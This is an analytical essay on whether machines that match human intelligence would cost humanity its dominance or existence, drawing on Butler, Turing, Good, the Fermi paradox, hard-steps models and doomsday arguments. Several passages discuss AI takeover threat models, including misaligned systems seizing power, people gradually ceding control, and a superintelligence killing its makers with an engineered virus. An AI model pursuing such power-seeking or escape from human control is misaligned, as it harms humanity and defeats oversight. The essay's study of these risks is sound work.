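# Human Uniqueness, the Loss of Human Dominance, and the Risk of Extinction from Machines

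## The argument from human uniqueness to human extinction

Humans are, so far as anyone knows, the only species that has built a technological civilisation. Their choices determine which forests stand, which rivers run freely, and which other animals live in captivity, live in reserves or go extinct. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent than other animals, or at least have a more general intelligence. Since the nineteenth century, writers have asked what would happen if machines matched or exceeded that intelligence. Some conclude that humans would lose their dominance and then die out, while others see no reason why people could not live alongside equally capable machines.

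The pessimistic reasoning has five premises:

1. Humans alone have general intelligence, the kind that supports science, planning and large-scale cooperation.
2. Human dominance rests on that intelligence.
3. Machines will match or exceed it.
4. Humans will then lose their dominance.
5. A more capable rival destroys those who lose dominance to it.

Together, the five premises imply that humans will go extinct. Most writers accept only some of them, so the list is mainly useful for showing which ones each writer rejects.

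Dominance here means the position of the agents whose choices chiefly decide what happens on Earth, including what happens to others. Displacement is a smaller loss, in which machines take over a role, a resource or a territory from humans, whether or not anyone dies. A translation agency that replaces its staff with software displaces them but leaves human dominance intact. A misaligned AI (artificial intelligence) is a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and an AI takeover is the seizure of effectively all power by such systems. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that some experts set the bar higher, at the combined intelligence of humanity. These experts use "artificial general intelligence" for systems that could automate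 most of the tasks people now do. Premise 3 covers both levels, and much depends on which one a writer means.

### Which uniqueness matters

"Humans are unique" can mean two things. Cosmic uniqueness is the claim that no other technological civilisation exists in the region of the universe considered. Cognitive uniqueness is premise 1. The argument concerns dominance on Earth, so it requires premise 1 to hold only there. A civilisation around another star would make premise 1 false as literally stated, since its builders would also have general intelligence, but the version limited to Earth could still be true.

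Detecting a radio beacon from a civilisation a thousand light years away would not change why humans dominate Earth or how much machines threaten that dominance. Cosmic uniqueness does raise the stakes, because losing the only technological civilisation would be a greater loss than losing one of many. The lack of signals from other civilisations may also be some evidence about how civilisations tend to end.

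Even on Earth, the argument can still work with a weaker premise 1, which says only that humans have far more general intelligence than any other animal. If elephants turned out to have full general intelligence, that would count against premise 2, because elephants would have the trait but not be dominant.

### Butler, Turing and Good

This reasoning predates the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. He compared the lever with the engines of the steamship Great Eastern and judged that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants. He thought that human use played the same role for machines that natural selection plays for living things, and that people were steadily giving machines a power of self-regulation that would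 serve them as intellect serves humans. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors as the dominant beings on Earth.

Butler's argument goes as far as premise 4 and stops there. He expected man to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and probably to live better under its rule than he does in his wild state. His reason was that machines need people to build, feed and repair them, so the end of mankind would leave them as badly off as humans would be without their animals, or worse. He recognized that this would hold only until machines could reproduce on their own, a day he thought very remote. He closes the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he also imagines steam engines courting, but on its face he treats the loss of supremacy as reason enough for war, without any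 threat of extinction.

The British mathematician Alan Turing applied the idea to electronic machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. Turing disputed the common claim that nobody can make a machine to think for him. He described how machines might learn, and concluded that they would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, much as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas in the field, lists the talk under a potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover. Turing asserted premises 3 and 4 but did not address premise 5.

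The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, proposed a way for machines to go from matching humans to exceeding them. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for the computer company IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, that could design a better machine. That machine would design a better one still, leading to an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. Good thought this could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

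His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with a sentence that later readers tend to forget: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the explosion follows from the definition as long as there are better designs to find. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop that proviso, as the film-maker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Dropping it makes Good seem to be making a promise, when he actually left premise 4 open and relied on the machine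 to provide the answer.

### What is in dispute, and what could settle it

Studies of animal minds provide evidence about premise 1. Premise 2 is harder to test because it is a causal claim about a single case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, states flatly that human control over the environment and other species results from human intelligence, in a passage that the futurist group Transpolitica quotes in *The Control Problem*. He calls the worry that follows from this the "gorilla problem". Some ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that became human, and gorillas now live at the mercy of that lineage. But humans also differ from gorillas in speech, hands, numbers and the stock of knowledge that each generation inherits. Comparative biology, archaeology and the history of encounters between peoples can help to separate these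 causes. If human dominance came mostly from accumulated knowledge and organisation, a clever machine without them would be less of a rival, although a machine trained on humanity's written record has some of that knowledge from the start.

An argument from possibility supports premise 3. The food supply, the size of the birth canal, trade-offs with other organs and the materials available to biology all limited the evolution of the human brain. Stuart Armstrong makes this point in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* and sees no strong reason to think humans mark the upper limit of intelligence. I think almost any reader should accept this, because none of these limits applies to a data centre. However, the argument doesn't show when machines will surpass human intelligence, or that present methods will get them there. Tests of AI systems can provide evidence on both questions.

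Premise 4 does not follow from the first three, which imply only that humans will lose a monopoly. To conclude that humans will lose dominance, the argument must also assume either that machines will act on aims of their own and have the means to do so, or that people will hand decisions over to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes five properties that the word "intelligence" often conflates: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. A system may excel at mathematics yet have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge denied that this could last. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he replied to Good that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison assumes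 the point in dispute, because those animals did not design humans or choose what humans would want. The matter could be decided by evidence on how AI agents behave when they have some freedom of action, how well people can correct them, and how readily firms and governments give up decisions.

Expert opinion splits along these lines. Amadori and colleagues sort it into three doctrines, while warning that the boundaries are porous and that many experts hedge across them:

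- The extinction doctrine accepts that superintelligence is coming and expects humans to lose control of it, whether in a sudden takeover or by ceding control bit by bit.
- The dominance doctrine has much the same expectations of the technology but assumes that its operators will keep control. The first state or company to get there then gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Most humans lose their say in that future, and they lose it to other humans.
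- The replacement doctrine expects slower progress and no radically new powers. Machines take over some or nearly all human work, and people stay in the economy even if only as owners and consumers. This is displacement, perhaps on an enormous scale, without the loss of dominance.

Premise 5 is a universal generalisation, and it is false as stated, because gorillas and horses lost out to humans and still exist. A defender has to weaken it to claim either that it usually holds or that it holds in this case for specific reasons. Supporting the first claim requires a count of what happened to species and peoples that lost dominance. The second requires a theory of what goals powerful machines would have, and studies of whether they could physically kill everyone.

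### Three endpoints

"Destroys" is a loose word too. The extinction doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, predicts extinction or permanent disempowerment, which are very different things to live through. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints:

- **Human extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse:** humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, though people may survive.
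- **Permanent disempowerment:** humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, and every realistic means of regaining it, possibly while healthy and rich.

Any of these can count as an existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and each can happen without the others. A disaster could wreck power grids, factories and archives, leaving scattered farming villages that never recover industry. Civilisation would have collapsed permanently, but the survivors would still govern themselves. A prosperous population could also be disempowered if its governments handed law, industry and defence to AI systems through a series of sensible steps, until elections still happened but could no longer change anything those systems did.

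Extinction is a difficult case because it would normally end human civilisation and influence too. But suppose people freely chose, over centuries, to have only engineered descendants of another species, who kept the libraries and laboratories running according to inherited plans. The last *Homo sapiens* would die of old age with civilisation intact, and nobody would have taken anything from her. Whether humanity would have survived depends on how survival is defined, which is disputed. Sienicki and Sienicki assume that extinction does end humanity's prospects in the hazardous scenarios they assess, and they say that anyone who counts successors as a continuation of humanity must define continuity and revise the classification.

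The distinction matters for probabilities. Let F be some hazardous process involving AI, and write E_bio, E_civ and E_agency for the three endpoints. The overall existential event is their union:

E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency

So P(E_bio | F) cannot exceed P(E | F), and it may be far smaller. A person who puts 30% on E can consistently put 1% on extinction. She can multiply her probabilities of avoiding each endpoint to get her probability of avoiding all three only if she has grounds for treating them as independent.

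Predicting extinction requires more support than predicting either of the other two outcomes. A catastrophe could kill billions of people and still leave survivors. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that could ruin the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to reach those who remained. The claim that a collapse would be permanent also needs separate support, because a low estimated chance of recovery describes somebody's uncertainty and does not make the collapse irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction, but they keep these claims separate, which premise 5 badly needed.

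### The case for coexistence

The opposing thesis is that machines could have human-level general intelligence while humans continued to decide most of what happens on Earth. This is a claim about what is possible, so a person can hold it without believing that things will turn out well by themselves.

About eight billion human-level minds already exist. They vary a good deal in ability, and the cleverest do not rule the rest. Power among people depends on property, office, law, weapons and numbers at least as much as on intellect, and at present humans hold all of these. A new mind of ordinary human ability would start with none of them and would have to win them or be given them. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, people can also delegate a great deal without giving up control, so long as they keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise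 the arrangement. They add that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. If machines did become dominant, they might still depend on people, as Butler supposed.

The term "human-level" may poorly describe any machine that reaches the human level. Good thought that within ten years electronic units might run perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, and software, unlike a person, can be copied. A million copies of an average engineer, each working at a hundred times normal speed, could do far more than one average engineer. Good also doubted that machines would stay at the human level for long. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had thought it pointless to build a machine that was only as intelligent as a person, because having children is an easier way to produce human brains. Good replied, in a passage that Barrat quotes, that if anyone could build such a machine, one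 built at double the cost would fairly probably be ultraintelligent.

So the thesis comes in a modest version, about parity, which seems to me right but may describe only a short period. The bolder version, on which humans keep their position beside superintelligence, gets little help from the eight billion. It has to rest on what the machines want, or on methods of control that improve as fast as the machines do. Sienicki and Sienicki write the second condition as a gap between the capabilities of AI and the capacity to control it:

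G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Neither quantity has an agreed scale, as they acknowledge, and a growing gap does not prove that control has failed, since people may have started with more capacity for control than they needed. But the formula rightly focuses on whether the people in charge of the machines can keep up with them, which matters more than how clever the machines are.

Premise 4 and the opposing thesis contradict each other only if "will lose" means "must lose". Someone can think the loss is avoidable and still expect it. Good came close to that position in old age. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good recalled his sentence about the survival of man and suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

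## Astronomical and biological evidence on whether humans are alone

Even slow spacecraft could cross the Milky Way in roughly 100 million years, and the Galaxy is about a hundred times older than that. A spacefaring species that arose early would have had plenty of time to reach Earth, yet nobody has found any trace of one. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised this puzzle, now called the Fermi paradox, over lunch in 1950 when he asked his colleagues where everybody was. A related puzzle, the Great Silence, is that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has found no sign of technology around other stars.

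The lack of evidence for other civilisations is bad news for humans if the reason is that civilisations destroy themselves, but it has little bearing on the human future if hardly any planet ever produces one.

The expectation of company usually comes from an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961 for N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy:

N = R* · fp · ne · fl · fi · fc · L

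Here R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets in each such system. Life starts on a fraction fl of those planets, intelligence develops on a fraction fi of the planets with life, and a fraction fc of the intelligent species become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable. Astronomers know the first three factors fairly well, but the others are mostly guesswork, and published values of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

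### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. They illustrate the mistake with a toy example in which nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product of the best guesses is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would be expected to hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it holds none would be about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

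Sandberg and colleagues then repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, and the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the draws. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but most of that average comes from a minority of very crowded galaxies. If all nine factors were 0.05, the expected number would fall by a factor of 2⁹, from 100 to about 0.2. If all nine were 0.15, it would rise to about 3,800. Uncertainty about the factors therefore raises the chance of an empty galaxy even when the average stays the same, because low values probably leave the galaxy empty, while high values only add civilisations to a galaxy that would have had some anyway.

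"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" resamples published guesses for the terms of the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy. This gives a 30% chance that N is below 1, which the paper treats as humans being alone in the Galaxy, and a 10% chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰, which would mean being alone in the observable universe. The paper then substitutes its own ranges. The widest by far is for the origin of life, since nobody knows how often lifeless chemistry turns into something that reproduces and evolves. The paper centres that rate on one origin per habitable planet, which is generous, and gives it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With these ranges, N averages 27 million, but its median is only 0.32.

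The probabilities of being alone also depend on which observations one takes into account:

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in surveyed galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No interstellar settlement has reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

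The result in the last row is strong because its model assumes that civilisations capable of settling other stars do so, and that humans would recognise the results. The range of 50 orders of magnitude is also a judgement. A well-tested theory of how life begins, or the discovery of a second, independent origin of life, could narrow it drastically. But even without that range, the guesses in the literature give a 30% chance that the Galaxy is empty. An empty Galaxy should therefore not be surprising, though this is far from showing that it is empty.

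The economist Robin Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to give rise to a visible, spreading civilisation. People worry about whether the filter lies behind humanity or ahead of it. An observation such as the Great Silence most sharply lowers estimates of the factors about which people knew least. In the calculations of Sandberg and colleagues, it lowers the median fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, and the median lifetime of a civilisation by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humans will soon go extinct. This conclusion would fail if scientists could estimate the factors for the steps humanity has already passed to within about seven orders of magnitude.

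### What the searches exclude

The searches have covered less than one might expect from their fame. Sandberg and colleagues collected estimates of how far away various signals could be detected. Humanity's ordinary radio leakage today would be detectable only out to about 59 light years, so a planet just like Earth 100 light years away would go unnoticed. Deliberate transmissions like the one astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope could be detectable from roughly 100 to 4,800 light years away, depending on the estimate. Optical telescopes could detect very powerful laser pulses from about 200 light years away.

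Breakthrough Listen, one of the largest programmes, reported in 2020 on 1,327 nearby stars, about one in a hundred million of the stars in the Milky Way, at frequencies between 1.10 and 3.45 gigahertz. The widest limit comes from the Ĝ survey, which looked for waste heat. In 2015 it reported on 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a small number that were consistent with more than 50%. This rules out civilisations that have enclosed nearly all the stars in those galaxies, but not ones that use a tenth of the stars or only one.

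Searches are also limited by the type of signal they look for. Between about 1930 and 1990, a few powerful analogue transmitters broadcasting in narrow bands dominated Earth's radio emissions. Garrett (2026) points out in *SETI's blind spot* that most searches still look for signals of that kind, though human technology has moved away from them. A null result therefore rules out little beyond strong narrowband beacons from the stars observed. Many SETI researchers do not find the silence puzzling, because they have examined so little of the sky and so few types of signal.

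### The hard-steps model

The timing of human evolution offers a separate, biological line of evidence. Humans appeared when Earth was nearly five billion years old, and the Sun burns hydrogen for about ten billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter asked why these two times are so close, since the evolution of brains seems unrelated to the burning of hydrogen. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than the Sun ages, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it typically takes far longer to evolve than the Sun lasts, almost every planet runs out of time, and on the few where intelligence does evolve, it tends to appear late. Carter preferred this second explanation, which implies that intelligent life is very rare.

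His model divides the path to intelligence into steps. An easy step is practically certain to happen in the time available. A hard step would happen eventually, given unlimited time, but is unlikely within a planet's habitable life. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares it to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but against the odds in a dozen. If a planet must pass n hard steps, its chance of completing them by time t grows as tⁿ. Among the few planets that succeed within a habitable window of length τ, the last step comes on average at

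t / τ = n / (n + 1)

and the steps are, on average, τ / (n + 1) apart.

The even spacing holds however much the steps differ in difficulty. On a planet with a window of six billion years, a step that takes 600 billion years on average has about a 1% chance of happening, and a step that takes 60 trillion years has about a 0.01% chance. But if either step is considered on its own and does happen, it is about equally likely to fall at any moment in the window, so its average date is three billion years into the window. The fossil record can therefore provide evidence of how many hard steps there were, but almost none of how hard each one was.

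Carter first took the window for evolution to be the Sun's lifetime of ten billion years. Humans arrived halfway through it, which fits one hard step, or perhaps two. Later climate models suggested that the warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in only about one billion years. That shortens the window to about six billion years and places the arrival of humans five-sixths of the way through, for which the formula gives five hard steps (n = 5). Carter settled on five if evolution took place entirely on Earth, or six if life began on Mars. His six steps are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation. The gaps he could date look fairly even, at about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, but the model predicts a scatter about as large as the gaps themselves, so many other histories would have fitted it too.

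In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and Bonsall (2021) applied a statistical model to the dates of evolutionary transitions on Earth. They estimated that the expected waiting times for these transitions probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They assumed that intelligent life elsewhere needs comparable transitions.

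### Late because of oxygen

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, accept that humans appeared late in Earth's history but dispute Carter's explanation. Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason why humans should have been greatly delayed. Geologists have proposed several reasons, and the best documented is a lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been fit for humans for about 9% of its history. Open fires need about 88% of today's level. On this account, humans arrived late because Earth became habitable for them late, and no improbable step is needed to explain the timing.

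The hard-steps model also relies on the observation that each of its candidate steps seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give other explanations. Extinction may have erased earlier instances. A few species of the amoeba *Paulinella*, for example, acquired photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the lineage that led to plants. If they had died out long ago, nobody would know. The first lineage to succeed may also have taken all the available space, or destroyed the conditions that produced it, as oxygen-making bacteria ended the oxygen-free atmosphere in which life began.

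Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and the weak point of their alternative is that it requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. Carter had already treated that rise as part of biological evolution, and possibly as a hard step itself. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis began producing oxygen, the gas was bound to fill the atmosphere eventually. That still leaves a coincidence, because there is no obvious reason for oxygen to build up on roughly the same timescale as a star ages. They suggest that Earth may have been slow and that oxygen may build up sooner on other planets. Telescopes should eventually help to settle the question, because if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology should both be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

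Mills and colleagues raise a related doubt about the last step, human intelligence, which bears on cognitive as well as cosmic uniqueness. Crows use tools, wolves and dogs follow another animal's gaze, and octopuses solve problems even though their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny worm. One comparative review found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks precursors in other animals. This evidence counts against a difference in kind between human and animal minds, but it fits the weaker version of premise 1, that humans have far more general intelligence than other animals. Human-like intelligence may also have evolved several times among early humans and their relatives, and *Homo sapiens* may look unique because it displaced the others.

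### Inferring distant aliens from an early date

Under the hard-steps formula, the chance of producing advanced life grows as tⁿ, so with n = 6 a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce it. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear around them in the far future, which makes humans look strangely early. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calculates that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

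They explain this by proposing that civilisations have a deadline to evolve. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand rapidly, visibly alter the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The deadline comes when grabby civilisations have filled the universe, so anyone who sees no sign of them must have evolved early.

The model has only three unknowns:

- **The power n.** Hanson and colleagues estimate it from the history of life on Earth and take 6 as a middle value.
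- **The rate at which grabby civilisations appear.** They treat the present date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. Humans need not actually become grabby for this to work. Someone on a strange planet can estimate how high she could jump there, and so how strong gravity is, without jumping.
- **The speed of expansion.** If it were low, large altered regions should be visible in the sky. If it is close to the speed of light, the expanding civilisation arrives soon after the light that would reveal it, so few observers get a chance to see one coming. Since nobody sees such regions, Hanson and colleagues infer a very high speed.

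On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and humanity or its descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

Humans could still be alone in the Milky Way. If grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in this galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations become grabby. Odds that low would be discouraging for anyone who hopes that humans will become grabby.

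The existence of these distant civilisations remains a conjecture because the inference rests on a chain of assumptions. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, n is small and much of the puzzle about earliness disappears. It also disappears if planets around small, long-lived stars are unfit for advanced life, for instance because of stellar flares. Hanson and colleagues object that such explanations assume life must follow a path like Earth's, whereas life on ocean worlds would escape most of these hazards. The model also uses the absence of visible aliens to set the speed of expansion, so that absence can't be counted as evidence for the model.

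### AI as the Great Filter

The radio astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, links the silence directly to machines. AI advances quickly because it is mainly a matter of data and computation, while settling other planets means overcoming hard limits on energy and materials. He therefore expects most civilisations to develop superintelligence while they still live on one planet, where a single disaster can finish them. That would limit their detectable lifetime to 100 or 200 years. He multiplies the other factors of the Drake equation, using optimistic values, and gets

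N ≈ 0.01 L

so N comes to 1 or 2, consistent with the failure to find anyone.

The result depends heavily on optimistic values. Garrett assigns a combined value of 0.1 to the three factors for life, intelligence and technology, but notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. With those smaller values, the Galaxy would be silent even if civilisations lasted for millions of years, and AI would not be needed to explain the silence.

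A deeper objection is that a filter that replaces biological civilisations with machine ones does not explain why we see no other civilisations, unless the machines also die or stay out of sight. Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. In one, rivals give AI control of their weapons and a conflict escalates into nuclear war, which destroys both the biological civilisation and its machines. In the other, a superintelligence finds its makers a nuisance and kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus, but survives itself. Garrett himself says that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the Galaxy.

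Civilisations would have to destroy themselves almost without exception. N ≈ 0.01 L implies one new civilisation per century, or about 100 million in the Galaxy over ten billion years. If 99% of them left nothing behind, a million would remain, and a single one that spread could have reached every star by now. Sandberg and colleagues raise the same objection to every theory in which civilisations annihilate themselves.

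One possible explanation for why we see no machine civilisations is that they stay at home. The astronomer Popov suggested in 2026 that expansion reflects human motives such as prestige, which rational machines would not share. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) agrees about the human motives but rejects the conclusion, because what is rational depends on one's goals. A machine whose goal was to preserve knowledge, observe rare living planets or protect itself against disaster would have reason to send something outward, and it might use small probes or archives that nobody on Earth would notice. This argument seems right, and it makes it hard to believe that every machine civilisation would stay at home.

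The other explanation for the silence is that advanced civilisations survive but become undetectable. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) proposes that as technology accelerates, the period in which a civilisation emits signals that humans can recognise may shrink to decades. Garrett's 2026 paper likewise takes up Carl Sagan's suggestion that N depends on this detection window and not on the civilisation's lifetime. If so, a window of 100 or 200 years does not imply extinction, because the silence would also fit civilisations that last a billion years but stop broadcasting after their first century of radio.

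So the lack of alien signals gives no real support to premise 5, that a more capable rival destroys those who lose dominance to it. If anything, it counts slightly against the version of the pessimistic argument in which civilisations often arise and usually give way to machines that expand at full speed, because we should have seen those machines or they should already be here. If civilisations are very rare, it hardly counts against the same prediction about Earth, because there would be no earlier cases to observe.

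### The argument from typical observers

Some physicists think they can narrow down humanity's future without any astronomy. Raphael Bousso set out the argument in a 2015 essay for Edge, an online magazine. With no other information, a randomly chosen human has a 0.1% chance of being among the first 0.1% of all humans. The same should hold for intelligent beings in general, human or artificial. If humans or machines were going to flourish on Earth for many millions of years, everyone alive today would be among the very first intelligent beings. Bousso considers that extremely unlikely, and infers that humanity will probably end within the next million years.

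If 100 billion people have lived so far, and they are the first 0.1% of all humans who will ever live, the total will be 100 trillion. At about 130 million births a year, reaching that total would take a little under 800,000 years.

Bousso says the argument does not single out machines as the cause of extinction. It counts equally against a long-lived machine civilisation and a long-lived human one, since either would make present humans atypical. He also anticipates the objection that people ten thousand years ago would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. They would have been wrong, but if everyone in history bet on this conclusion, 99.9% of them would win.

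It is hard to decide whom to count. Bousso says that we should choose the group by general criteria not tailored to make humans special, and that we should pose the question before making the observation, but these rules still allow different groups. If the group includes every intelligent machine, a vast machine civilisation would make people alive today very early members, so such a civilisation looks improbable. If the group includes only humans, or only conscious beings and the machines are not conscious, the civilisation adds no members to the group. People alive today could then be typical even if machines replaced humans next century and lasted for a billion years.

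Hanson and colleagues also treat humanity as typical, but they compare it with other places where a grabby civilisation might begin. Their argument therefore allows each such civilisation to spread over a hundred thousand galaxies or more, even though its later members would vastly outnumber the people alive at its start. Bousso's way of counting would rule out that future. The two arguments apply the same principle to different groups and reach nearly opposite conclusions.

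There is also a dispute about whether existing at all is evidence that the total number of observers is large. Suppose a short future, with 200 billion humans in total, and a long one, with 200 trillion, start out equally likely. The chance of having any particular early birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the future is short and 1 in 200 trillion if it is long. A person who learns that she has an early rank should therefore favour the short future by 1,000 to 1, which leaves the long one a probability of about 0.1%. But some philosophers and physicists hold that one should first weight each possible world in proportion to its number of observers. The long future then starts with an advantage of 1,000 to 1, and learning her rank only makes the odds even. However, this rule also favours more populous universes before anyone has made any observations, which is awkward. Until the dispute is settled,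 the argument from typicality is too uncertain to predict when humans will go extinct.

### What uniqueness changes

Cosmic uniqueness raises the stakes of extinction without making it more likely. How far it raises them depends on what other civilisations would do with the space that humans left empty. (Aliens might also matter to a machine as possible trading partners, which could affect how it treats humans.)

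Suppose that humanity's descendants would one day make use of 1,000 galaxies. If humans die out first and leave no successors, other civilisations will eventually use a fraction f of them. Let r be the value that those civilisations get from a galaxy, as a proportion of what humanity's descendants would get. The share of the value that is lost is then

1 − f · r

If humans are alone, no one else can use the galaxies, so f is zero and all their value is lost. If f is 0.84 and other civilizations use galaxies just as well as humans would, the loss is 160 of 1,000 galaxies' worth, or 16%. If they get only half as much value from each galaxy (r = 0.5), the loss is 58%. If they fill their galaxies with misery, r is negative and the loss is greater than 100%. In every case, the eight billion people alive now die, and no value of f makes up for their deaths.

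The figure of 0.84 is Maxime Riché's best guess in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025), based on simulations by Tristan Cook. Riché also gives a conservative estimate of 64%, from earlier work by Lukas Finnveden. He concludes that if other civilisations would do about as well as humanity's descendants, ensuring that humanity spreads into space matters much less than ensuring that it has good aims when it does. He gives the prevention of nuclear and biological catastrophe as examples of work that would matter less by this measure.

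Both estimates depend on a contested theory of choice, and which theory is used affects f more than any telescope observation has. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act indicates, so a person who believes that a vast universe contains exact copies of her will treat her choice as evidence of what they choose. Universes with more civilisations contain more of these copies, at least until the civilisations begin to crowd one another out, and the calculation gives those universes extra weight. The 84% includes this weighting, so it is not the probability that aliens exist. When the copies are not counted, Riché judges the hypothesis mostly incorrect, and his table suggests values below 50% on Cook's figures and below 1% on Finnveden's.

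The other supports are weak as well. Riché obtained the 84% by measuring areas on one of Cook's published charts, pixel by pixel. He speculatively estimates that accounting for stars that burn out before anyone reaches them would lower the figure to 79%. The assumption that aliens have values about as good as humanity's is based on little more than the idea that humans are not special. One point in his favour does not depend on evidential decision theory. Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, so if humans die out but other complex life survives, another species might eventually build a civilisation here.

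The formula also assumes that whatever kills humanity leaves the galaxies free, as a pandemic would. A superintelligence that killed everyone and then expanded would take the 1,000 galaxies itself, leaving little for other civilisations to recover, however many there are. The loss would then depend mainly on what the machines did with those galaxies.

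## Tests and incidents involving present AI systems

Premise 1 of the pessimistic argument holds that humans alone have general intelligence. On Earth the most likely exceptions are now machines, and tests can show how far AI systems share the abilities behind science and planning. Premise 4, that humans will lose their dominance, needs evidence of another kind, about how models weigh human interests and what AI agents do when they have some freedom of action. (An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.)

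### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to find out by trial and error what each control does, what counts as winning and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which released the games in March 2026, designed them to require only very basic knowledge, so wide reading is little help. It tested them on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The foundation counts actions to measure how much experience of a game a player needed to learn it.

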